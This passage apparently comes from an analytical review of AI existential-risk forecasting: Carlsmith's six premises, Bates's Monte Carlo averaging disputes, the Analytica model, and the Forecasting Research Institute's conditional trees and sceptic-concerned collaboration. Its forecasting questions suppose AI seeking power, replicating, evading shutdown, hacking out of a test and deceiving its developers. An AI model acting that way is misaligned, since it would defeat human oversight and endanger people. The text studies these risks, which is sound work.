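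Specialists don't have a clearly better record, either. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined a separate exercise in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change between June and October 2022. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The six premises also cover engineering, business, regulation and war, and nobody has a proven record in all of these.

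But participants underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so most, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it. Language models scored well above expectations on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions across many subjects (MMLU) and reading long texts (QuALITY). Good Judgment's panel gave AGI a 12% chance of existing by 2043, which already looks low.

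Short-term forecasting may also teach habits that fail on longer questions. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year. There is an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) that it won't happen within ten years, and in that case a forecaster who always said 0% will have a better record than one who always said 2%. A good record on questions that resolve in a year or two can therefore come partly from expecting little to change.

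Critics also doubt how hard superforecasters have thought about AI. A participant in the 2022 tournament, commenting under Carlsmith's post, disputed that most superforecasters there had engaged with the arguments in any depth and said that their own subgroup had barely argued at all. This criticism applies less to Good Judgment's project because its forecasters had to respond to a long report premise by premise.

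The superforecasters' misses on AI benchmarks are most relevant to the first premise, on which they were already more confident than Carlsmith. Those misses don't show that 25% for high-impact failures is too low. That estimate depends on how companies and governments react to early accidents, which is similar to the questions on which superforecasters earned their reputation, so it probably deserves real weight. The 5% for disempowerment is harder to rely on because it depends on how capable the AI systems would be when somebody tried to stop them. The superforecasters have underestimated AI's capabilities before and may be doing so again.

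## Simulations built on the six premises

The reviewers and superforecasters gave widely varying estimates for Carlsmith's premises, and an average hides most of that variation. In 2022 and 2023, some modelers tried to preserve it by drawing at random from the estimates for each premise thousands of times and looking at the range of resulting values for the overall risk. One of these simulations produced a headline risk of 1.6%, although nearly all the people whose estimates it used thought the risk was higher.

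### Forty-two people and 5,000 combinations

The 1.6% comes from *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Bates, 2022). Alex Bates, a health economist who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Froolow, wrote the essay for a contest in which the FTX Future Fund offered prizes for changing its mind about AI. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if someone invents AGI, and gave 3% as an example of a figure that would make it change direction. After the fund collapsed, Open Philanthropy ran its own contest, which drew 135 entries, and awarded the essay a $25,000 third prize. The judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries, according to Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*.

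Bates searched online forums for models that put a probability on each step towards an AI catastrophe, and found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews that reused it. The fund's question differed slightly from Carlsmith's, so Bates ran a new survey, dropping the 2070 deadline, assuming that someone would invent AGI, and adding a step to exclude deliberate misuse. Forty-two readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, the LessWrong forum and the blog Astral Codex Ten answered, and fourteen described themselves as at least marginally expert.

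| Step, assuming the earlier ones | All 42 | The 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AGI is at first much harder to build than misaligned AGI that looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
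| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Total, when asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The averages are geometric means of odds. That calculation doesn't work with answers of 0% or 100%, so Bates changed them to 1% and 99%. The experts' averages are close to the whole group's except on disempowerment, which accounts for most of the difference between the two products.

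For the simulation, Bates borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such a large universe. It works like this:

1. For each of the six steps, pick one respondent's answer at random.
2. Multiply the six answers together.
3. Repeat 5,000 times.

The six answers in a run usually come from several people. Bates treated the product of each run's six answers as the risk in one world we might be living in. The risk was below 3% in about half of these worlds and 50% or more in about 5%. The geometric mean of odds across all 5,000 worlds was 1.6%, while the ordinary mean was 9.65%.

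### Why most of the products are below the mean

Suppose half of a group answers 0.9 to every question and the other half answers 0.3. If each step's answer is drawn independently from the group, two steps give four equally likely products: 0.81, 0.27, 0.27 and 0.09. Their mean is 0.36, but three of the four are below it. With six steps, the mean is 0.6⁶ = 0.047, the median is 0.020, and about two thirds of the products are below the mean.

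The answers in this example are symmetric, since 0.9 and 0.3 are equally far from 0.6, so the skew in the products comes from the multiplication. If the answers are also skewed, with a few very low ones, the typical product falls even further below the mean.

Bates explained the effect by noting that one very low answer lowers the total by more than the highest possible answer can raise it. If the typical answer is 60%, drawing 10% instead divides the total by six, while drawing 100% raises it by only two thirds.

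Bates tested this part of the essay, and it is sound. When the simulation used Carlsmith's own values, each varied at random by no more than 1%, the skew almost disappeared. When it used the original answers from Carlsmith and his reviewers, most totals were again low. So the pattern comes from wide disagreement about the steps and doesn't depend on this particular survey.

### Seven totals from one survey

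The overall risk is harder to state, because the essay and the discussion below it contain at least seven totals calculated from the same people's answers.

| Calculation | Total |
|---|---|
| Ask for the total directly, then take the geometric mean of odds | 23.2% |
| Take the geometric mean of odds at each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the ordinary mean | about 17.3% |
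| Take the ordinary mean at each step, then multiply | 9.74% |
| Mix people's answers at random, multiply, then take the ordinary mean | 9.65% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | about 2.3% |
| Mix people's answers at random, multiply, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

The essay presents the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% as the effect of taking uncertainty seriously, but the first figure comes from averaging before multiplying and the second from multiplying before averaging. Bates admitted that this switch was slightly naughty. The fourth and fifth rows also show that finding the ordinary mean of the mixed products doesn't require a simulation. Multiplying the six step means gives the same answer, apart from random variation and a few missing responses.

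The main dispute was about which mean to use. A commenter who worked at the FTX Foundation argued for the ordinary mean, using a bet as an example. Suppose you think an event's probability is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, so your overall probability is 25%. A bet that pays $80 if the event happens and loses $20 if it doesn't is then worth taking, because it gains you $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, so you would reject the bet because it seems to lose $11 on average.

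The essay's own results provide a simple check on its headline figure of 1.6%. If 5% of possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 0.05 × 0.50 = 2.5% to the overall probability, which is already more than the headline figure.

Another commenter defended combining forecasts with the geometric mean of odds because it has scored best in researchers' tests on complex events. That is a good reason to use it on people's opinions, but Bates used it on possible worlds. Neither interpretation of the numbers supports 1.6%. If each product is the risk in a world we might be in, the laws of probability require the ordinary mean, which is 9.65%. If the numbers are opinions, it makes more sense to combine each person's own total, as the same commenter recommended, which gives 2.3%.

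Bates replied that both means had reasonable defences, expressed only a weak preference for the geometric one, and said the argument over averages distracted from the distribution. This was a large concession, because the fund had treated figures outside the range 7% to 35% as a major change to its views, and 9.65% is inside that range.

### Sceptics created by the sampling

Mixing answers from different people also lowers the total. Of the 42 respondents, Bates reported that five gave exactly one answer below 10%, two gave two, two gave three and one gave four, so ten people (24%) gave at least one. But if everyone answered all six questions, a random combination of answers has at least a 37% chance of including one. Sampling spreads the low answers that a few sceptics gave together across many more combinations, most of which would otherwise have had moderate totals.

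In the table, the ordinary mean is 17.3% when each person's answers are kept together and 9.65% when they are mixed. Bates estimated that correlation between people's answers might be roughly halving the result, and thought this was tolerable when the uncertainty spans an order of magnitude.

Whether to keep the correlation depends on where it comes from. If some people are gloomy and give high answers to everything, mixing might remove a bias. But the correlation may have a common cause in the world, since a very capable AI could be both harder to align and harder to stop. Mixing would then discard real information. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) makes a related point about a different model, which has several layers of protection against AI. Someone with no idea whether each layer will hold should expect a higher chance of catastrophe than first appears, because of how the layers relate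 to each other.

The headline estimate also depends on a few extreme answers. When a commenter suggested dropping the outliers, Bates removed the lowest tenth of the estimates, and the geometric mean rose to about 7%. Bates called this sensitivity an important limitation that the essay had overlooked.

### Whether the products are possible worlds

Bates cared most about the finding that we probably live in a low-risk world, and defended it with an analogy. An estate agent tells you that your new house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then tells you that the chance is 50% if a man called Smith wired the house and about 1% otherwise. You would then want to find out who did the wiring, because you would sell a Smith house and do almost nothing about any other. Likewise, Bates argued, funders should find out whether AI risk is high or low before they plan for a middling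 risk that may not exist.

The story works because the two kinds of house are real and the builder knows how they differ. The survey provides no such information. One commenter imagined two respondents who both answer 50%. The first thinks the outcome depends on something like a coin flip in 2040. The second thinks alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible, and can't tell which. Only the second believes in two kinds of world, but the simulation treats both respondents the same because it has only their 50% answers.

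Even if the kinds of world are real, funders need to know whether they can affect which one we get. Suppose a quarter of experts say alignment will almost certainly be easy, and the rest say it will almost certainly be hard. The difficulty might be a fixed fact about the technology, in which case alignment research may change little. But it might depend on whether careless developers can build AGI, which governments could influence.

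Some of the low-risk worlds aren't safe. The survey's third question is about whether AGI will avoid being deliberately misused, and a low answer makes the product small. So a run can count as "low-risk" because a respondent expected someone to order an AGI to do something catastrophic. The essay states that it covers only out-of-control AI, but readers could easily take "we probably live in a low-risk world" as more reassuring than it is.

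### Adding a race against the clock

Bates's second essay, an entry in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest, kept the survey but changed the model's structure. Carlsmith's premises give the chance that every step towards a catastrophe happens, but they don't include the order of events. Bates pointed out that AI can't destroy humanity if a pandemic or an asteroid does it first, or if researchers have already solved alignment.

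The new model gives each step a date as well as a probability, and each simulated history ends with whichever of these comes first:

- An out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe.
- Something else does, such as an asteroid, a pandemic or a permanent totalitarian government.
- Researchers solve alignment so completely that the risk of out-of-control AI falls to zero.

The model also includes the deliberate use of AI to cause a catastrophe, but as a single chance event without its own date. To show that structure alone could change the risk estimate, Bates kept the probability of each step at its average and drew only the dates at random. The estimated risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 9.8% with Carlsmith's structure and 6.7% with dates added.

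The risk fell because the respondents' dates for a catastrophe and for solving alignment overlapped. The median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how Bates asked, and the median date for solving alignment was 2060. By the medians, alignment is solved a few years too late, but a simulation that draws from all the dates also includes the responses, about a fifth of the total, in which alignment is solved first.

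For example, suppose three people expect a catastrophe in 2045, 2055 and 2065, and alignment in 2040, 2060 and 2080 respectively. The median dates are 2055 for catastrophe and 2060 for alignment, so catastrophe comes first. Pairing every catastrophe date with every alignment date gives nine combinations, and alignment comes first in four of them. If each person's two dates stay together, alignment comes first in only one case out of three. Bates described drawing each date at random from the survey answers, which suggests that the simulation mixed different people's dates, just as the first essay mixed their probabilities. If so, mixing may account for part of the fall here too.

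The 9.8% and the first essay's 1.6% come from the same survey. They differ because the second essay used average probabilities at each step, so its starting point corresponds to the ordinary mean of 9.65%, while the 1.6% is a geometric mean of the same spread. Adding dates lowered the risk by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%. Comparing the 6.7% with the 1.6% would make this look like an increase.

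It is still unclear how much this reduces the overall risk. Bates acknowledged that some of the lost probability went to other disasters. The model may also subtract the cases where researchers solve alignment in time twice, because a respondent who gave 57% for disempowerment may already have allowed for them. A complete technical solution would cut the risk to zero only if every developer used it.

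The model estimates how much delaying AGI would help, which Carlsmith's structure can't do. In the model, inventing AGI in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halved the risk of an out-of-control catastrophe, and each year of delay added about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome. Bates wasn't confident that the model was good enough to estimate this. The result depends heavily on the assumption that alignment gets solved with time, but solving it might instead take money, talent or access to more advanced AI.

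Bates argued more broadly that people had worked much harder on the probabilities in AI risk models than on the models' structure. One structural change, made by someone who disclaimed any expertise in AI risk, had moved the result by about a third. Bates expected that experts could easily find larger effects.

### The Analytica version

Bates had hoped that MTAIR would soon replace the survey numbers with better ones. The project's next publication, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (Sammy Martin, Lonnie Chrisman and Aryeh Englander, August 2023), instead used the estimates that Open Philanthropy had already collected from reviewers. It describes an interactive model, built on Carlsmith's six premises, that anyone could run in a web browser.

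A user sets six sliders and sees the resulting probability of catastrophe. The user can also select one or more reviewers, Carlsmith, or the median at each premise, and compare the results. The article gives 9.15% as the reviewers' median, which is probably the product of the medians at each premise, since the median of the reviewers' own totals was just under 3%.

Bates had drawn from a pool of actual answers, whereas Martin and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the reviewers' answers on each premise. They converted the probabilities to log odds and used a normal distribution with the same variance. The simulation then draws a probability for each premise from its curve and multiplies the six together. The result is a second-order probability of the kind MTAIR had planned to use.

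They read the output as showing a 50% chance that an expert would put the risk below 1% and a 10% chance that an expert would put it above 15%. But only four of the twelve actual reviewers gave totals below 1%, and three gave 30% or more. The model draws each premise independently, so, as with Bates's sampling, most of its simulated experts hold combinations of views that no reviewer held.

Martin and colleagues gave the best explanation of what was wrong with the 1.6% figure. They started with Carlsmith's 5% and gradually increased the uncertainty around each of his six probabilities. The median total risk dropped to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly moved, because the mean of a product equals the product of the means when the uncertainties are independent, however wide the spread. They called the apparent fall in risk an illusion, since being less sure of the inputs is no reason to think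 the risk is lower.

The method had worked for the Fermi paradox because Sandberg, Drexler and Ord wanted to know how much of the distribution lies below a threshold, and a wider spread changes that. Suppose there is a 50% chance that our galaxy contains a million civilizations and a 50% chance that it contains only ours. The mean is about half a million, but there is still a 50% chance that we are alone, so an empty sky isn't surprising. Someone estimating the risk of catastrophe needs the mean instead. If the probability is equally likely to be 3% or 33%, the risk is 18%.

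Reversing the model makes the illusion easier to see. Suppose humanity survives only if it solves two problems, and the chance of solving each is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3. As before, the product has a mean of 0.36 and a median of 0.27, but it is now the probability of survival. The median risk of catastrophe is therefore 73% and the mean is 64%, so the same kind of uncertainty appears to make the world more dangerous. Martin and colleagues were unsure whether a model of AI risk should multiply the probabilities of the conditions for catastrophe or of those for survival. They suggested building both, but the 2023 version included only the first kind, which is Carlsmith's.

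### Weighing Carlsmith's premises against history

The Analytica model also lets users adjust for reasons to distrust the whole argument. Martin and colleagues called these outside-view considerations, because they compare AI with broad classes of past events instead of working through the steps. They discussed five:

- Humans have displaced other species, and AGI might be like a new, more capable species.
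- Past predictions of human extinction have been unreliable, partly because forecasters underestimate how hard people will work to prevent a disaster they can see coming.
- It would be a remarkable coincidence to live in the most important century in history, though unusually fast economic growth makes the claim more plausible.
- Forecasts about the distant future have a poor record when nobody could check them along the way.
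- People have often overestimated how much a new technology would change society.

The user rates from 0 to 1 how strongly such considerations point to a catastrophe, and chooses how much weight to give them relative to Carlsmith's premises. The model then combines the two using those weights.

These inputs are the least well supported part of the model. A rating of how strongly a weak record in futurism suggests catastrophe isn't really a probability. As in MTAIR's original plan, a user who distrusts the argument still doesn't know what figure to use instead. The comparison with a new species also overlaps with Carlsmith's reasoning, so a user who gives weight to both may count one argument twice. Martin and colleagues called their approach simplistic and hoped others would improve on it.

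### What the workshop wanted to change

The PIBBSS fellows who discussed this model in a workshop objected mainly to its premises. They found the trillion-dollar threshold awkward because an AI might take power by manipulating people, or by gaining resources legally as people came to rely on it, and do little visible damage until it was in control. It was also unclear whether money spent defending against AI should count towards the trillion.

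Their most important criticism concerned the premise about alignment difficulty. It can be true even if some developers build aligned systems, which might help defend against misaligned ones. Anyone estimating the later premises therefore has to average over very different situations. In some, aligned AI is already containing the misaligned systems. In others, a series of smaller accidents has led to strict controls, or a misaligned system has appeared too suddenly for anyone to respond. Several participants wanted to split the premise into two questions, whether anyone would build misaligned APS systems and how hard it is to build aligned ones. They also wanted the model to show how detecting misalignment would affect decisions to deploy.

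The participants thought "advanced capability" was too vague and suggested replacing it with skills that researchers could measure, such as hacking, economic manipulation and spreading propaganda. The order in which an AI acquires its abilities could also matter. A system that understands its situation before it can plan well might make clumsy attempts at manipulation that serve as a warning. The participants also wanted to give the outside view as much weight as Carlsmith's premises, instead of the lower default. They pointed out that rapid change could cause a catastrophe without any AI seeking power.

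Most of these changes would require asking experts new questions, because the reviewers' existing answers can't be divided up. Someone who gave 40% for alignment difficulty didn't say how much of that reflected careless developers and how much reflected the technical problem.

### What a user could learn

The reviewers' table shows who disagrees with whom about which premise. Bates used a first simulation to estimate which of these disagreements most affect the total risk, comparing runs with a risk below 3% to runs with a risk above 35%. Answers about incentives were much the same in both groups, so settling that question would tell us little about the total. Many of the low-risk runs had an answer of 20% or less for alignment difficulty, but almost none of the high-risk runs did. Answers about disempowerment also differed clearly between the groups, and Bates recommended more research on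 whether people could contain a misaligned AI.

This is a rough measure of the value of information, and probably the most useful result in the essay. It doesn't depend on which of the two means is used, though it is still affected by mixing people's answers. It also doesn't show whether research could settle either question, which a funder would need to know before paying for that research.

The second essay lets users ask what happens if AGI comes earlier or later, which they can't do with the reviewers' table. In the Analytica model, users can replace any reviewer's answer with their own and immediately see the effect. They can also run the model for one reviewer at a time without the added uncertainty, which keeps that person's answers together and avoids creating hypothetical experts. For understanding a disagreement, comparing reviewers this way is probably more reliable than using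 the fitted curves.

None of these simulations can distinguish differences in what people expected from differences in how they read the question. Bates noticed that respondents had different ideas of what "alignment" meant, and others wanted to give two separate peaks instead of one number. The sampling treats all of this as uncertainty about the future, so a badly worded question widens the simulated range of risks just as a real disagreement would.

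## Conditional trees and the search for questions that explain disagreement

Carlsmith's reviewers, the superforecasters and the people Bates surveyed all put numbers on steps that someone else had chosen. In two other studies, the Forecasting Research Institute also let participants propose the nodes. It was looking for events that people could check within a few years and that would change their minds about AI catastrophe. If two people disagree mainly because they expect different things to happen by 2030, finding out whether these events happen should bring their views closer together. The studies found some informative events, but none that explained much of the disagreement.

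### From an expert's worry to a question with an answer

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. A typical interview had four steps:

1. The expert gives a probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, meaning that fewer than 5,000 people are left.
2. The expert thinks of events that would change that probability if they happened by a given year, often 2030, and picks one that is at least 10% likely.
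3. The expert says what the probability of extinction would be if the event had happened.
4. Assuming that it has happened, the expert does the same for a later year, such as 2050, and then for 2070.

The result is a conditional tree, a simplified Bayesian network that ends in extinction or survival. As in MTAIR's model, a link only has to mean that one event is evidence about another. Interviewees learned the format in about ten minutes.

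Their answers were usually too vague to judge later, so a team of writers turned them into 75 precise questions. One expert, for instance, imagined AI taking away many people's control over their own lives in some area of administration, followed by an inadequate response. The finished question is whether, by 2030, AI systems do any one of several things, such as freezing the assets of 1% of a country's people for a year or keeping 5% of its voting-age citizens out of a national election. This is more precise, but it no longer requires the response to be inadequate, which was part of the expert's worry.

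Eight superforecasters then supplied most of the forecasts, a division of labour that MTAIR had also considered. They spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions, and about 20 minutes on each of the few the researchers kept. Eleven experts who were worried about AI also gave forecasts, but each answered only a handful of questions.

### What an answer is worth

The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much learning the answer would be expected to change someone's forecast. Let U be the catastrophe, C the event in the question, and p the person's current probability of U. Then:

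VOI = P(C) × D(P(U given C), p) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), p)

D(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

D measures the size of a change from p to q, and is zero if the forecast stays the same. Because of the logarithms, a rise of 0.1 percentage points gives a much larger D if the forecast starts at 0.1% than if it starts at 15%.

In the institute's other study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give an example. Someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and thinks a certain event is 20% likely. If it happens, the forecast falls to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the forecast rises to 29.7%. As in Carlsmith's update on the superforecasters, the two outcomes have to average out to the starting point:

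0.20 × 0.062 + 0.80 × 0.297 = 0.25

With base-10 logarithms, the value of information is 0.0127, and more than four fifths of it comes from the unlikely outcome. That number means little by itself, so the researchers divide it by the most that any question could be worth to this person. The perfect question would reveal whether the catastrophe happens, and its value is:

maximum = −p × log(p) − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

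For p = 0.25 the maximum is 0.244, so the event in the example scores 5.2% of it. For someone who puts p at 0.1%, and so is already almost certain, the maximum is about 70 times smaller. Without dividing by the maximum, every question would score close to zero for sceptics.

### The questions that scored best

The table gives mean scores as a percentage of the maximum. The expert figures come from only four to six people per question.

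| Question | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the global response doesn't reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI locks many people out of money, voting, travel or other basics | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
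| Experts think extinction-level pathogens are possible and will be cheap to make | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI investment is high, alignment looks very hard, and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

One superforecaster accounts for most of the 3.55% in the second row. This person thought the lockout was only 0.5% likely but would have raised their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which gives a score of about 25%. The other seven forecasters' scores averaged roughly 0.5%. A single strong opinion also raises the top row's score. McCaslin and colleagues kept such answers because an outlier in a small sample may represent a real school of thought. That is reasonable, but it means replacing one forecaster could reorder the list. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically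 significant.

The two groups disagreed most about the last row. Experts found the absence of an aligned AGI the most informative event, and it made them more worried. Superforecasters became slightly less worried on average, perhaps because they thought a world without aligned AGI would probably have no AGI at all.

The study's main result comes from comparing the interview questions with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions scored nine times higher on average with the superforecasters (p = 0.025). Dropping the one extreme answer about the lockout would reduce this to roughly six times.

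The comparison also makes the interviews look better than they are. Platform users choose questions that interest them, such as whether AI will make films or win at robot football, rather than questions meant to inform forecasts of extinction. The researchers had also filtered the interview questions to favour those the same superforecasters had already found informative, but selected platform questions for popularity. As a check, they included two interview questions picked at random from the bottom half, which scored 0.02% and 0.26%. The best platform question scored 0.28%. Much of the interviews' advantage may therefore come from the filtering, which anyone could apply to a cheaper pool of questions.

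Seven of the superforecasters later estimated the risk of extinction under all 16 combinations of answers to four high-scoring questions: the lockout, the pathogens, the million deaths and the power-seeking AI. On average, they would think extinction 10.7 times as likely as before if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as likely if none did. But the group's average forecast had risen from 0.25% to 0.94% since the main survey, mostly because two people had roughly quadrupled theirs. With so few forecasters, two people changing their minds can shift the average as much as most of the events in the study would.

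The method is labor-intensive. Experts were willing to give interviews but much less willing to forecast afterwards. McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview and using language models or paid crowds for some of the work.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the institute brought 22 people together for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents jointly look for evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the team expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them. Both groups forecast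 the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting a million years.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a forum. Every two weeks, each person also had a call with someone from the other side, in which both tried to summarize the other's view and suggest cruxes. From about 250 ideas, the team chose 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts that took about an hour.

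The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, so the medians still differed by a factor of more than 160. Little of this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said it was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that sounds like it came from the arguments, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

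In the study, each side could list the other's main arguments much as that side would have put them. This is fairly good evidence against the complaint that superforecasters simply hadn't absorbed the case for worry, but it doesn't rule out a subtler misunderstanding. A person can recite an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them. A version of the study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

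### The best shared crux

The next table shows the median answers to some of the top questions. The concerned group started at 25% and the sceptics at 0.10%. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group concludes that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
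| Developers try to disable an AI that cost $10 million or more after it seeks power | 30% | 30% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers, including Soares, Nanda and Shah, halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other and fight for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
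| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |

Each group would learn most if its own kind of expert changed their minds. Concerned participants would cut their estimates sharply if leading alignment researchers did, but the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs at all. If people whose reasoning they trust changed their minds, there would presumably be new evidence behind it, so participants probably didn't mean that they would copy their peers.

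To find questions that would bring the two sides together, the team used a second measure, the value of discrimination. It compares how far apart two people are now with how far apart they can expect to be once they know the answer. The METR question did best. The calculation for the middle pair, a sceptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael (both names are aliases), runs as follows:

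- Blake starts at 0.20% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points.
- If METR reaches that conclusion, Blake moves to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, and the gap widens to about 30 points.
- If it doesn't, Blake moves to 0.196% and Yael to 19.4%, and the gap narrows to about 19 points.
- Blake thinks the conclusion is 15% likely and Yael 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds gives 22%.

Weighting the two gaps by 22% and 78% gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, a reduction of about one point, or 4.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues report 5.35%, because they measure disagreement with logarithms instead of subtracting.

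Even this small convergence appears only because Blake thinks the worrying result is less likely than Yael does, which lowers the combined probability used in the calculation. By Yael's own probabilities, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because Blake hardly moves in either case and Yael can't expect to move on average. The 5% is in effect what an observer who trusted both of them equally would expect.

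Some questions would increase disagreement. The one about alignment researchers would widen the gap for its median pair by about 10% in expectation. The concerned member would become more worried if the researchers didn't change their minds, which both members think is likely, and the sceptic's view would stay the same either way.

No single question could close much more of the gap between the two sides, for two reasons. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%. If both sides agreed that some event would settle the matter, they would have to disagree strongly about how likely it is. Several events together might close more of the gap, but the 5% figures can't be added up, because nobody asked for forecasts that assumed more than one event.

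The conditional forecasts are also shaky. One question asked about two incidents before 2030 in which AI kills people, the second deadlier than the first. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned group's median risk after such incidents was 37%. When they spent an hour on the question, it was 17%, so the incidents went from raising their estimate of the risk to lowering it. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Ten participants thought a year of 15% world economic growth before 2070 would raise the risk, and eight thought it would lower it.

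### What the 2030 questions leave out

Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said this would never happen.

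Sceptics expected the delay because they thought a long tail of important jobs would still need people, robotics would progress slowly, and businesses would take years to adopt what laboratories invent. They gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without anyone deploying it widely, while the concerned group gave 4%.

The groups came much closer to agreement when the team asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. The set included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in how people rate their own lives.

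| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any of these periods | 40% | 30% |

The columns don't add up because each figure is a separate median. The bottom row's forecasts, for the year 3000, are the least reliable in the study, and two people who agree on them could still disagree about almost everything a government should do this decade. But the row does show that most of the sceptics weren't complacent, and several said that even a 1% risk would be far too high. The two groups also disagreed about the chance of mass death, not just about whether a few people would survive. Their median probabilities that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100 were 32% and 1%.

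The groups also disagreed about what a capable AI would want. Concerned participants thought that many goals would give an AI reason to remove humans, because people might interfere or because they use resources it needs. Sceptics accepted that such goals were possible but saw no reason to think they were much more likely than harmless ones. They wanted to see such behaviour in real systems first.

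That demand reflects a broader disagreement about theory. Sceptics distrusted arguments with many steps, and tended to list what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities. One concerned participant pointed out that their own side instead listed what would have to go right for humanity to survive. Multiplying the probabilities favours the outcome whose conditions are not listed, as it did when Martin and colleagues reversed Carlsmith's model.

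This reflected different views of how the world changes. Sceptics started from the observation that change is usually slow and that people respond to danger, while concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humans would go on living safely beside something smarter.

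This explanation is plausible but much less secure than the forecasts. It comes from the researchers' reading of comments and calls, and they didn't measure anyone's trust in theory separately. The groups also differed in profession and social circle, so it is hard to say whether their views of theory produced their forecasts or something else produced both.

### What would count as an answer

Most of the questions run until 2030 and might not resolve even after an alarming incident, such as an AI agent breaking out of a test and hacking into another company's computers.

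The collaboration's power-seeking question counts autonomous hacking as power-seeking, so the break-in would satisfy its first half. The second half requires the developers to try to disable or destroy the AI system afterwards. Halting the agent for a day or repairing the test wouldn't obviously count.

The METR question would also stay open. Resolving it requires a conclusion that leading models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory, and a break-in is only indirect evidence of those abilities.

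One conditional-tree question was whether, by 2030, developers or experts would conclude after a costly incident that a leading laboratory's AI had behaved deceptively. On average, the superforecasters gave this a 32% probability and the experts 66%. An agent's false denial that it broke a rule wouldn't be enough by itself, because the question requires both a costly incident and an explicit finding of deception.

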